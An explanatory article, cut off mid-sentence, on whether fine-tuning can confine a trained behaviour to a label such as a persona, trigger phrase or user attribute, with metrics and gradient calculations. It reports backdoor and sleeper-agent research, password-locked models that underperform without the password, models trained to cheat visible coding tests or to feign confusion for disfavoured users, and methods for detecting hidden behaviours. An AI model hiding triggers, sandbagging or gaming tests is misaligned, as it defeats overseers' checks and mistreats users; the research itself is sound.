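# Can fine-tuning tie a behaviour to a narrow label? Pretrained associations and the limits of fine-grained control

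## What it means to tie a trained behaviour to a label

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text. Developers use it to change how a model behaves, and they often want the change to apply only under some condition, such as for one persona or one group of users. The label is the word, name, attribute or fixed piece of context that the developer wants the behaviour to depend on. Research papers also call it a trigger, prefix or context. A conditional behaviour is one that the model should show only when the label is present. Researchers disagree about how reliably fine-tuning can produce one, and experiments so far have had mixed results.

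Suppose a company sells a chat assistant with a menu of personas and wants a playful tone for only one of them. ChatGPT has a similar menu, and OpenAI's help page describes the Quirky personality as playful and imaginative and the Default one as clear and neutral. OpenAI also limits where each personality applies, so a user who has picked a chatty one and asks for Python code should get ordinary code. The company in the example collects a few thousand playful replies, puts the persona's description in front of each, and fine-tunes the model on them. The tone may still appear outside that persona. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit of mentioning goblins that spread beyond the "Nerdy" persona, the only one for which training had rewarded it.

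### From pretraining to a selectable persona

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in books, web pages, code and conversations. To predict what a character in a story or a poster on a forum will write, it has to learn how such people talk. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls the characters that a model learns to simulate in this way personas. The model also learns links between concepts, such as between a food and a country's politics, or between the word "playful" and puns. These pretrained associations are in place before fine-tuning starts.

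Developers next train the model on dialogues until it reliably plays a helpful assistant. This assistant is the default persona, the character users meet when no system prompt asks for another. A system prompt is text placed before the conversation that sets the model's role or instructions. In *Shaping your agent’s personality*, OpenAI advises developers to set tone and level of detail there. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, prompted three models to play 275 roles and compared the models' internal activity. The activity for each role differed mainly in its distance from that of the default assistant. For one of the models, Gemma 2 27B, the researchers could also examine the version from before dialogue training, and they found nearly the same arrangement.

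Many experiments on conditional behaviour use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) gives the standard definition, in which LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, $\Delta W = BA$, where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank $r$ of 32, LoRA trains about 262,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. The added matrices act on every input, whether or not the prompt includes the label, such as the playful persona. A behaviour can therefore depend on the label only through how the changed weights respond to the text of the prompt.

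### Uptake, leakage and transfer

Uptake is how often the trained behaviour appears when the label is present, and leakage is how often it appears when the label is absent. Transfer means that the behaviour extends to new instances of the same condition. For example, the playful persona shows transfer if it was trained only on travel and cooking examples but stays playful on a tax question. Readers can easily mistake a good score on one of these measures for evidence about the others.

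Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, define the first two formally. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known quirk, so that they can test tools for finding it. Uptake is the expected share of prompts containing the trigger on which the model $M$ gives an output from the set $\mathcal{Y}(x)$ of outputs that count as the behaviour:

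$$r(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{trig}}}\big[\mathbb{1}\{M(x) \in \mathcal{Y}(x)\}\big]$$

Leakage ($r_c$) is the same average over prompts without the trigger. They call a high $r$ necessary but insufficient, since a model that gives the target output for every prompt also has a high $r$. To isolate the trigger's effect, they keep the rest of the prompt the same. For example, one of their models has a trained bias towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, and they test it on two sets of medical exam questions that differ only in whether the trigger feature appears in the case description.

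Measured leakage also depends on the prompts used to test for it. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, study ways to keep a model from absorbing harmful habits along with useful ones. They score leakage under prompts that range from no system prompt to an unrelated persona. They separately score the model's behaviour under the label itself, two paraphrases of it and two one-word edits. In the playful company's case, a user might write "be whimsical" instead of picking the persona from the menu. A playful reply could then count as welcome transfer or as leakage, depending on what the company intended.

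The model can learn when to show the behaviour only from its training examples, and these may not settle where the boundary lies. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When the poisonous recipes made up 20% of the data, the model gave no harmful answers to general questions such as how to make a quick buck. It gave harmful answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when the user complained of boredom on a fishing trip. These answers are leakage if the condition is "a recipe with fish in it", but rather weak transfer if it is "anything to do with the sea".

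Models with the same uptake can differ widely in transfer. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small models on geometric facts about 5,175 cities, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between cities, using examples in which the cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. On new examples of that kind, the median model was right 89% of the time. On questions that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and models at the bottom of that range had fitted the fine-tuning task as well as those at the top. The experiment did not involve a label, but a developer who tied a behaviour to a label and measured only uptake would likewise be unable to tell which models transfer well.

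### Measuring narrowness

A single number can combine uptake and leakage. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, define narrowness as the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. If $B(s; s_{\text{tr}})$ is the rate under prompt $s$ after training under prompt $s_{\text{tr}}$, and $\mathcal{S}_{\text{off}}$ is the set of other test prompts, then

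$$\Delta(s_{\text{tr}}) = B(s_{\text{tr}}; s_{\text{tr}}) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}_{\text{off}}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{off}}} B(s; s_{\text{tr}})$$

They leave out of $\mathcal{S}_{\text{off}}$ any prompt that explicitly asks for the behaviour, because a model that jokes on request has leaked nothing.

Suppose the company finds playful replies 90% of the time under the playful persona, 30% with no system prompt, 6% under a professional persona, 12% under a candid one and 72% under a whimsical guide persona. Average leakage is (30 + 6 + 12 + 72) / 4 = 30%, and narrowness is 60 percentage points. Dropping the whimsical guide from the test lowers average leakage to 16% and raises narrowness to 74 points, with no change to the model. The average also hides that most of the leakage occurs under the whimsical guide. A second model with 60% uptake and no leakage would also score 60 points,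 though most companies would care which model they had. Some of the 30% with no system prompt may predate the training, since the original model may have joked occasionally. So narrowness is most useful when reported with the separate rates and the original model's rates on the same prompts.

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose all the company's playful examples happened to come from its phone app, which adds the line "Platform: mobile" to every request. The table gives invented rates of playful replies for four models the training might produce.

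| Outcome | Playful persona, mobile line | Playful persona, no mobile line | Other personas, no mobile line | Other personas, mobile line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uptake | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Spread to everything | 90% | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| Intended scope | 90% | 89% | 6% | 7% |
| Attachment to another cue | 90% | 12% | 6% | 84% |

Failure of uptake is the easiest of these to notice. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tried to raise 24 traits in three models by prompting, worked examples, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In 24 of their 240 attempts, the target trait barely changed.

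After plain fine-tuning, a trained behaviour often appears whether or not the label is present. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to cheat on coding tasks by writing programs that pass the visible tests without solving the problem. The label was the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." The model cheated 69.0% of the time under that prompt and 69.5% under others, a narrowness of −0.5 points. Plain fine-tuning can also leave a behaviour mostly confined to its label. When the same researchers taught a model to mention goblins, with three other system prompts as labels, it did so on average 63.8% of the time under the label and 0.4% elsewhere.

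Attachment to another cue is harder to detect. In the table, a tester who compares only the first and third columns gets the same two numbers, 90% and 6%, for each of the last two models. To tell the models apart, the tester needs prompts that separate the label from whatever came with it in training. Dubiński and colleagues found a real case of this problem. They mixed examples of insecure code, which can make a model broadly harmful, with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 22.3% when a system prompt told it to format the answer as a Python string, a format nobody had chosen as a label.

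### Two views of what sets the scope

On one view, which might be called the training-data view, fine-tuning can write almost any condition into a model if the examples pick that condition out. Hunter and colleagues start from a version of this when they say that models reliably learn their training distribution given enough samples. What matters then is which examples are suitable. The recipe in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) has three kinds: prompts with the true label, prompts with a wrong label and prompts with no label. For each example $k$ the training loss is

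$$L_k = \begin{cases} \text{cross-entropy on the desired reply} & \text{if the true label is present} \\ D_{\text{KL}}\big(M'(x_k)\,\|\,M(x_k)\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $M'$ is the model in training and $M$ the original. The lower line is a KL penalty, a term that punishes the model for moving its output probabilities away from a reference model's. Examples with no label count five times as much as the others. A wrong label that closely resembles the true one, with the ordinary response attached, makes a near-miss negative. For people who hold this view, leakage usually means that such examples were missing.

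On the rival pretraining view, similarity learned before fine-tuning determines how widely a trained behaviour applies. Marks and colleagues describe training an assistant as refining one of the characters the model can already simulate, so training a new habit also brings out whatever other traits fit a character with that habit. Yang and Park make the stronger claim that the internal representation a model happens to form in pretraining determines what fine-tuning can reach.

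The labels "playful" and "whimsical" have similar meanings. If the company trains on playful examples alone, supporters of both views expect the playful tone to appear under "whimsical" too. Their predictions differ once the company adds whimsical prompts with ordinary replies. On the training-data view, these examples should stop the tone from appearing under "whimsical", and a sufficient variety of them should let the company set the boundary wherever it likes. On the pretraining view, the tone should decrease under "whimsical" but persist under labels the examples didn't cover, such as "mischievous" or "jolly", and suppressing it under every neighbouring label should make the model somewhat less likely to use it under "playful". Testing neighbouring labels left out of training would therefore help distinguish the two views.

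The simple form of the pretraining view implies that if two labels have unrelated meanings, a behaviour taught under one should not spread to the other, even without contrast examples. The training-data view does not imply this, because training only on playful replies does not teach a model to answer any other way. Zhao and colleagues found evidence against the simple form. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each under a system prompt with no particular meaning, "The session number is 849172." On general questions outside finance, the model gave harmful answers 57.1% of the time with that prompt and 48.8% of the time under other prompts. When they added a KL penalty that held the model to its original responses under the default prompt, the rates became 68.8% and 3.3%.

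That fix is consistent with the training-data view, since an extra constraint in training stopped the leak. But the penalty applied to only one prompt and also reduced leakage under several others, which suggests that the prompts share something inside the model. Zhao and colleagues think it is the default persona. If they are right, a label's similarity to that persona matters more than its similarity to other labels.

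The regularity of the spread also supports the pretraining view. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports experiments that fine-tune models on unsafe or flattering behaviour in one subject area and test them in another. After a probit transformation, which stretches percentages near 0 and 100, the rate of the behaviour in the second area rises linearly with the rate in the first. For a given pair of areas, the slope is about the same across model families, sizes and common training settings, but it depends on which layers the researchers train. It is 0.63 for the bottom three layers and 0.37 for the top three. Training only the last few layers could preserve the behaviour in its own area without unsafe transfer to the other, so researchers have some control over the slope even though it is very regular.

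Hunter and colleagues found something similar for whole traits. Fine-tuning also shifted traits it did not target, typically by about a quarter as much as the intended effect. The pattern of these side effects in one model predicted the pattern in others fairly well (rank correlation 0.71), but the correlation between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same model was only 0.42. If training only selected a persona that pretraining had already formed, the choice of method should matter less than this, and Hunter and colleagues count the result as evidence against the strong form of persona selection.

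## Experiments that train on labelled examples

On the training-data view, a developer who wants a condition to hold should include contrast examples, in which the label is missing or different and the model responds as it ordinarily would. Several groups have trained models this way. One model showed the trained behaviour on every test prompt that met the condition and on none that nearly met it. Another model's behaviour showed no sign of depending on the condition once the researchers changed the topic and the questions.

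### A model that takes sides over fruit

The model that lost its condition comes from a study of favouritism. The researchers tested whether a model trained to favour users who share its taste in fruit would also favour users who share its politics. They chose fruit because safety training was unlikely to interfere with such a neutral topic. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model.

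In the first experiment, a system prompt gave the model a taste, such as an unwavering preference for limes. The user's message mentioned the user's own taste and opinions and asked whether the model agreed with a claim about politics or language-processing research. The example answer sided with the user's opinion if the user also liked limes, and took the opposite side if the user disliked them. The researchers used 20 fruits, with 20 wordings each for the model's taste, a user who shared it and a user who didn't, so that the model would learn the pattern instead of memorising keywords.

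The final training set had about 4,000 examples, half of them agreeing with the user. The researchers balanced the two subjects and the position of the correct option because earlier models had learned unintended patterns, such as always arguing for answer B. They generated the example answers by instructing the same model to agree or disagree, and it was much better at agreeing. It sided with a user's political opinion as instructed 95.4% of the time, but only 39.0% of its attempts to oppose an opinion about language research were good enough to use.

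The fine-tuned model learned to agree selectively on held-out questions of the kind it had trained on. The researchers then tested it on questions about philosophical claims, keeping the same wordings for tastes but replacing the fruits with five film genres. The tastes matched in 100 questions and clashed in another 100. Over three runs, the fine-tuned model sided with users about as often as the original model had in both sets.

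In another run, only 25% of the training examples agreed with the user. This model failed to learn the condition even on familiar questions. Instead, it learned the more common response as a general habit and became less agreeable to everyone. On the film and philosophy test, its agreement with users fell from 83.5% to 69.0% when tastes matched and from 72.0% to 67.0% when they clashed. The original model already favoured like-minded users by 11.5 percentage points, and the training reduced that gap to 2 points.

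The second experiment tested helpfulness rather than agreement. The researchers trained the model on 6,000 helpful answers to multiple-choice questions and 6,000 refusals or hedged answers. Users who shared the model's taste got the helpful answers, as did users whose profile mentioned only unrelated facts, such as a job and a hobby. Users with the opposite taste got the refusals or hedged answers.

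For the test, a system prompt told the model that it strongly supported the Democratic party and that the user was a Republican. When asked for the smallest prime number ending in 5, the model considered the right answer, then claimed to be confused and said it didn't know. The model did not hedge this way when the prompt described the user only through traits that correlate with being a Republican. The researchers called the transfer weak. They judged it mostly by reading examples, and some of the hedging answers still hinted at the correct option.

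### How much the failure proves

The researchers concluded that a model can learn to treat users differently according to their attributes, but that the result is brittle. That conclusion seems fair for this model and training set, but the experiment is much weaker evidence that fine-tuning in general cannot make a behaviour depend on a user's attributes.

The film test changed both the questions and the group at once. The condition might have held with new questions about fruit-lovers, or with the old questions about film-lovers. The researchers considered both of these tests but chose the harder one. They also used only 100 questions, which gives a rate near 80% a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. Finally, they used a single model and stopped training as soon as it did well on familiar questions. Longer training might have increased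 or decreased the transfer.

The condition was also unusual because it was a match between two preferences, which no single word in the prompt could signal. A persona's name is a much simpler label, since the model only has to detect it.

The model may not have learned to compare preferences. In the wordings the researchers describe, the system prompt always expressed a liking for the fruit. A model could have fitted every example by opposing any user who disparaged a fruit, without using the preference in the system prompt. Examples in which the model and the user both disliked the fruit would have ruled out this shortcut. The shortcut would also have worked for films, so the difficulty of comparing preferences can't fully explain the failure there. What the model learned seems to have depended on fruit, on the trained questions, or on both.

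The party test hints at a more general effect. A user described as a Republican has not disparaged anything, so if the clash caused the hedging, the model must have drawn on its associations with the two parties. But the researchers did not report how often it hedged with Democrats or with users of no stated party, and without those rates we cannot rule out that it hedged with everyone.

### Fixed phrases and wrong codes

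Models have learned conditional behaviours much more reliably when the label is a fixed piece of text. Many examples come from research on backdoors, which are conditional behaviours that an attacker hides in a model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes one that, like the fruit experiment, concerns agreement with the user. A small model learns to name a country's capital correctly even when the user suggests the wrong city, but to endorse the user's suggestion if a certain phrase comes first. In a case where the backdoor works, the model follows wrong suggestions almost 100% of the time with the phrase, and its accuracy without the phrase stays at about 88%.

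Safety researchers were already using labels of this kind in 2024. Zhao and colleagues cite work from that year by Greenblatt and colleagues as a case in which developers deliberately tied a behaviour to a password. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) examines a password-locked version of Google's Gemma 2 that answers multiple-choice questions almost at random without the password. It also describes *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), which found that such conditions can survive later safety training, and that training against the bad behaviour could even teach the model to hide its trigger better. This early work focused more on whether a condition lasts than on how narrow it is, but it left little doubt that fine-tuning can install one.

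The recipe with true, wrong and missing labels in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* is a better test of narrowness. Goel, Wang and colleagues made 4,760 small fine-tunes, each meant to bring up its own topic, such as the NBA, only when the user's message began with the right code.

Without a code, the test models leaked very little about their topics. The researchers asked each model 20 ordinary questions and had another AI guess the topic from the answers. For one set of models, the guesses averaged 1.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 means almost no relation to the true topic. The score was 2.31 when the label was a single inconspicuous character at a random position in the message. This suggests that labels that are harder to detect leak more.

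The models learned the behaviour less reliably, and often did not bring up the topic in response to a single question with the right code. Only the first three digits of the six-digit code were meant to matter, yet some models did not respond to codes with particular endings. The researchers attributed this to imperfect training. Each model was trained on only 270 question-and-answer pairs, using a LoRA of rank 1, the smallest possible, so limited capacity may also have contributed.

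The pattern is roughly what the pretraining view predicts when a developer suppresses a behaviour under neighbouring labels. Two codes that differ by a digit are similar inputs to a model, so contrast examples that change the weights to weaken the response to one code tend to weaken the response to the other. But the experiment did not compare similar codes with dissimilar ones, so the pattern could instead be due to too little training.

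### Near-miss negatives and the edge of a label

A label can also be a meaning that users express in many different words. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai trained four models with such conditions, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In their main example, the model ignores the user's request and quotes Voldemort when the user expresses an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Most of the training data was ordinary instructions, and the rest was split about evenly between examples that met the condition and near misses that did not.

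The finished model quoted Voldemort on 100% of the test prompts that met the condition and 0% of those that did not. This is the cleanest result among these experiments, partly because the researchers kept training each model until its condition worked reliably. Early in training, the Harry Potter model also quoted Voldemort on a substantial share of prompts that did not meet the condition, so stopping then would have produced a much less clean result. The fruit researchers stopped training as soon as they had good results on familiar questions, so the two studies also differ in how long the model had to learn when the condition applied.

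Another of the four models reliably takes on a political slant only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a position on policy. A third responds to openly racist messages. Its trained behaviour becomes more likely as the messages get more extreme, and mild remarks usually don't trigger it. Because this label has no sharp boundary, the measured leakage would depend heavily on which borderline messages a tester chose.

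Even the Harry Potter model treats inputs near its label differently on the inside. To measure this, Haselhorst and colleagues took a clean model and trained it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. They then compared the two models on 518 groups of 10 prompts each. If $\bar{s}(G)$ is the average difference in activity for a group $G$, its z-score is

$$z(G) = \frac{\bar{s}(G) - \mu_{\text{ben}}}{\sigma_{\text{ben}}}$$

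where $\mu_{\text{ben}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{ben}}$ are the mean and standard deviation for harmless prompts. A score above 1.645 puts a group in roughly the top 5%.

Prompts about Harry Potter without the obsession scored z = 6.09, and prompts expressing obsession with a fictional franchise scored 5.01, though neither group meets the condition. The first figure varies little across the paper, from 6.06 to 6.16, but the researchers elsewhere give 2.74 and 3.01 for the second. All of these values are above the threshold but far below the score of 204 for prompts that do meet the condition. The scores measure internal activity, which need not affect what the model writes.

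Still, the internal response may be hard to remove. The researchers also tried adding a penalty that pulled the model's activity on near-miss prompts back towards the original model's. Depending on the strength of the penalty, uptake fell from 100% to between 35% and 44%, and the model began to misfire on 6% to 13% of the prompts that should have had no effect. One explanation is that a model recognises this label with the same features that respond to its neighbours, so suppressing them damages both. That would favour the pretraining view. However, the researchers tried this on only one of their four models, and the penalty may just have made training harder.

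### Dialect as a label

The fruit study's first experiment changed the topic and the task together, but an experiment with dialect kept the label and changed only the task. *Do LLMs Condition Safety Behaviour on Dialect?* (2025) describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 7,000 medical requests. Half were in African American Vernacular English and paired with bad advice, and half were in Standard American English and paired with sound advice. The test used general questions, such as how to make money quickly, in both dialects.

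An AI judge scored 10 answers to each version of each new question, and on every question the model gave worse answers to the African American Vernacular version. The model also gave some harmful answers to the Standard American English versions of three questions. So the contrast examples produced a clear difference between the dialects but did not confine the harm to one. A penalty that preserves the model's default persona might have reduced this leakage, but the experiment did not include one.

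Before the training, the same model had answered almost equally well in both dialects, but it may still have associated dialect with particular traits. *AI chatbots are 'alarmingly' biased against dialect speakers* (Burke, 2025) reports that in nearly all of researchers' tests, models like ChatGPT attached stereotypes to dialect speakers. Such an association could make dialect easier to use as a condition. Alternatively, the model may have learned a narrower cue than dialect, because a language model had rewritten the requests into dialect and may have relied on a few stock spellings. The test questions came from a similar process, so they would not have shown whether the model had learned dialect or the narrower cue.

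A second result from the same study suggests that a dialect can become a label without anyone intending it. The author tested an existing model that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice written only in Standard American English, with no contrast examples for dialect. On most questions, the model gave better answers when the user wrote in African American Vernacular English. The effect was uneven, and the set of questions was small.

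### What separates success from failure

These experiments differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference mattered. Research on access control helps because it varies some of the same factors within one study. Companies may want an assistant to answer a question from a manager and refuse the same question from a junior employee. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six small models to do this for imaginary companies with 20 roles. For each question, the training data included helpful answers for two permitted roles and refusals for an unauthorised role and a made-up role.

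The researchers then tested three kinds of user that the models should have refused. The table gives the range of refusal rates across the six models, on questions from an existing dataset and on questions written for the imaginary companies.

| Role given with the question | Existing questions | Company questions |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up role | 97.2–100% | 75.5–95.8% |
| Real role without permission | 66.0–76.0% | 50.0–70.0% |
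| Corrupted version of a role label | 56.2–66.8% | 40.3–62.0% |

The training data had contrast examples for both made-up roles and real roles without permission, yet the models handled made-up roles much better. The correct response to a made-up role is always refusal, so the model can decide from the role alone, whereas it has to compare a real role with the question.

A simple case shows why this is harder. Suppose sales and finance staff may each ask only about their own department. Let $r$ be $+1$ for a user in sales and $-1$ for one in finance, and let $q$ be $+1$ for a question about sales and $-1$ for one about finance. Suppose the model adds up separate evidence from $r$ and $q$, and answers when $ar + bq + c > 0$. To answer the two permitted combinations, it needs $a + b + c > 0$ and $-a - b + c > 0$, which add up to give $c > 0$. To refuse the other two, it needs $a - b + c < 0$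 and $-a + b + c < 0$, which add up to give $c < 0$. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so the model needs an internal feature for the combination, which a fixed label does not require. Language models can compute combinations like this, but fine-tuning has to find or build the right feature.

The results for corrupted labels show why contrast examples are useful. The models were trained without any examples of corrupted labels, and they often answered users whose labels were corrupted. In a related test, the researchers trained a version that only decides whether to grant access, and tested it on users who falsely claimed authority in their messages. It resisted 70% of these attempts, and 87% when the training data included examples of such claims.

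The model's prior knowledge also seems to matter. Almheiri and colleagues found that the models separated authorised from unauthorised users better when the label was a job title than when it was a number such as 1.2. They suggest that titles like "CEO" and "Researcher" are easier for a language model to tell apart than numbers.

Refusals learned through fine-tuning can become much less reliable on a different benchmark. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) trained two models to refuse database questions that required tables or columns the user's role could not see. About half of the training examples were refusals. The researchers scored refusals with F1, calculated as $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of refusals that were correct and recall $R$ is the share of forbidden questions the model refused. On new questions from the benchmark used in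 training, Mistral-7B scored 0.933 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.878. On a second benchmark, with more varied databases and longer lists of permissions, they scored 0.663 and 0.646.

Without fine-tuning or worked examples in the prompt, Llama had scored 0.713 on the first benchmark and 0.633 on the second, so nearly all of its improvement was limited to the kind of database it had trained on. Mistral kept more of its gain, rising from 0.552 to 0.663 on the second benchmark. Its main problem there was refusing too often, since 44% of its refusals went to users who had permission. Without fine-tuning, a separate check that compared each database query with the user's permissions scored 0.839 with Llama and 0.816 with Mistral on the second benchmark.

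Klisura and colleagues put the permissions in the prompt, so the models had all the information they needed to decide. The drop in performance resembles the fruit model's failure on films and philosophy, even though this experiment used far more data and a condition the researchers could check exactly. It suggests that balanced examples can teach a comparison in one setting without teaching it in general. A named persona with contrast examples is therefore a favourable case for a developer, at least on requests like those in training. A rule such as "be brief with users who know more than the question suggests" is much riskier, because the model has to infer both what the user knows and what the question suggests, then compare them, and users will express both in ways the examples never covered.

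## How a training step for one label changes the response to another

Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, so a training example with one label can change the response to a prompt with a different label. A short calculation gives the approximate size of this effect for one training step.

Let $f_\theta(x)$ be a number that describes the model's response to a prompt $x$, such as the log-odds of a playful reply over an ordinary one. Here $\theta$ is the list of trainable weights. The gradient $\nabla f_\theta(x)$ is a list of the same length, and each entry gives the rate at which $f_\theta(x)$ changes with one weight. The loss $\ell$ measures how far the output is from its training target. One step of gradient descent on $x$ changes the weights by

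$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\ell'\big(f_\theta(x)\big)\,\nabla f_\theta(x)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\ell'$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. For another prompt $x'$, a small change in the weights changes the output by about $\nabla f_\theta(x') \cdot \Delta\theta$. Substituting the step above gives

$$f_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(x') - f_\theta(x') \approx -\eta\,\ell'\big(f_\theta(x)\big)\;\nabla f_\theta(x')\cdot\nabla f_\theta(x)$$

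Only the inner product on the right involves $x'$. The output for $x'$ moves in the same direction as the output for $x$ if the inner product is positive, moves in the opposite direction if it is negative, and does not change if it is zero. The approximation leaves out terms of order $\eta^2$, which are small when the learning rate is small.

Suppose a model had only two weights, and the gradient of its output was (3, 1) for a prompt labelled "playful" and (2, 1) for one labelled "whimsical". The inner product of the two gradients is 7, and the inner product of the playful gradient with itself is 10. A training step that raises the playful output by 1 therefore raises the whimsical output by 0.7. The output for a prompt with gradient (−1, 3) would not change. The lengths of the gradients matter as well as their directions, so a prompt's output can change a lot just because it is sensitive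 to small changes in the weights.

### The version for language models

A language model's output is a probability for every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, extended the calculation to this case. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, starts with a model that makes a single prediction. If the model trains on an example $x_u$ with correct answer $y_u$, the log-probabilities it gives for another example $x_o$ change by

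$$\Delta \log p(x_o) = -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x_o)\,\mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\,\mathcal{G}(x_u, y_u) + O(\eta^2)$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the gap between the model's predicted probabilities and the target, which is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other answer. $\mathcal{K}$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, is a table of gradient inner products, one for each pair of possible answers. $\mathcal{A}$ adjusts the result so that the probabilities still sum to one.

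Ren demonstrates the effect on a model that recognises handwritten digits. After one training step on an image of a 4, the model gave a higher probability to the answer "4" when shown a 9, which looks similar. Its predictions for a 0 barely changed.

For a reply with many tokens, the calculation treats the prompt and reply as one sequence and adds up the contributions of each token in the training reply. Two prompts that differ only in a persona's name share nearly all their text, so their gradients are likely to be similar before fine-tuning starts.

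To test the account, Ren trained language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 question-and-answer examples and tracked the probabilities they gave to other replies. Rephrasings of the training reply became more likely at first and less likely later, while randomly scrambled versions became less likely throughout. Surprisingly, a reply that belonged to a different training question kept becoming more likely, even though it did not answer the question in the prompt. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain some hallucinations. The effect also resembles what a developer would call leakage, since a reply taught in one context became more likely in another.

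Because of the gap term, contrast examples with ordinary replies have little effect on average at the start of training, when the model already gives ordinary replies without the label. They counteract the behaviour only once it has started to appear without the label. This may be why the Harry Potter model that Haselhorst and colleagues trained showed the behaviour on near misses early in training but not at the end.

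### Two labels with similar gradients

A linear model shows the effect that contrast examples have to counteract. Label A is "playful" and label B is "whimsical", represented by vectors $a$ and $b$ of length 1 with cosine $c = a \cdot b$. The model's output for a label is the inner product of its weights with that label's vector, so the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the label's vector. Both outputs start at 0, and the developer wants the output for A to be 1.

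If the developer trains on A alone, every step moves the weights along $a$. The output for A reaches 1 when the total update is $\Delta = a$, which has length 1. The output for B is then $b \cdot a = c$. With a cosine of 0.9, B's output changes 90% as much as A's.

Now suppose the developer adds a contrast example that holds B at 0. The update has to satisfy $a \cdot \Delta = 1$ and $b \cdot \Delta = 0$. The shortest one that does is

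$$\Delta = \frac{a - c\,b}{1 - c^2}, \qquad \|\Delta\| = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}$$

The model can meet the condition exactly as long as the two vectors differ, but more similar labels require a larger update.

| Cosine between A and B | B after training A alone | Update length, A alone | Update length, B held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 2.29 |
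| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 7.09 |

The update must be longer because the developer can use only the part of $a$ that $b$ lacks, and at a cosine of 0.99 that part is small. If something limits the update's length, uptake falls instead. With the length capped at 1 and B held at 0, the output for A reaches only 0.44 at a cosine of 0.9 and 0.14 at 0.99. A penalty on weight changes or stopping training early could impose such a limit. This may be one reason Haselhorst and colleagues lost more than half of the uptake when they added a penalty on near-miss prompts, although a linear model only crudely approximates the model they trained.

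A longer update can also have larger effects on unrelated prompts. If the gradients of those prompts pointed in random directions, the average squared change in their outputs would be proportional to the squared length of the update. Holding B at 0 would then multiply that average by about 5 at a cosine of 0.9 and by about 50 at 0.99.

Prompts related to A and B are a more practical worry. Let C be a third label, such as "mischievous", that appears nowhere in the training data. If its vector is $g$, then after the contrast training its output is

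$$g\cdot\Delta = \frac{g\cdot a - c\,(g\cdot b)}{1-c^2}$$

The next table takes a cosine of 0.9 between A and B and tries several positions for C.

| C's cosine with A | C's cosine with B | C after training A alone | C after also holding B at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.70 | −0.11 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.84 |

When C is closer to B than to A, the contrast example almost removes the leak under C. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar benefit when a penalty on the default prompt reduced harmful answers under several other prompts. But when C is closer to A, the contrast example makes the leak worse, and in the last row the output for C overshoots the target for A. Here the contrast example fixes the output only at B, and its effect on other labels depends on where they lie.

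The training-data view and the pretraining view are both partly right. As the training-data view suggests, the developer can impose any pattern on labels whose vectors are linearly independent. But those vectors come from pretraining, and they determine the response to every label the developer leaves out. *Containing Spillover with Minimal Supervision* reports a similar problem in language models, where fine-tuning on a limited amount of data showing good behaviour was not enough to stop a narrow harmful habit from affecting other contexts.

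### A lower bound on spillover

The linear example covers the effect of one edit on one other input. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove a more general lower bound on how much a model's outputs must change across a population of other inputs.

They define spillover as the average squared change in the model's output on an evaluation population $D$, such as all the prompts without the label:

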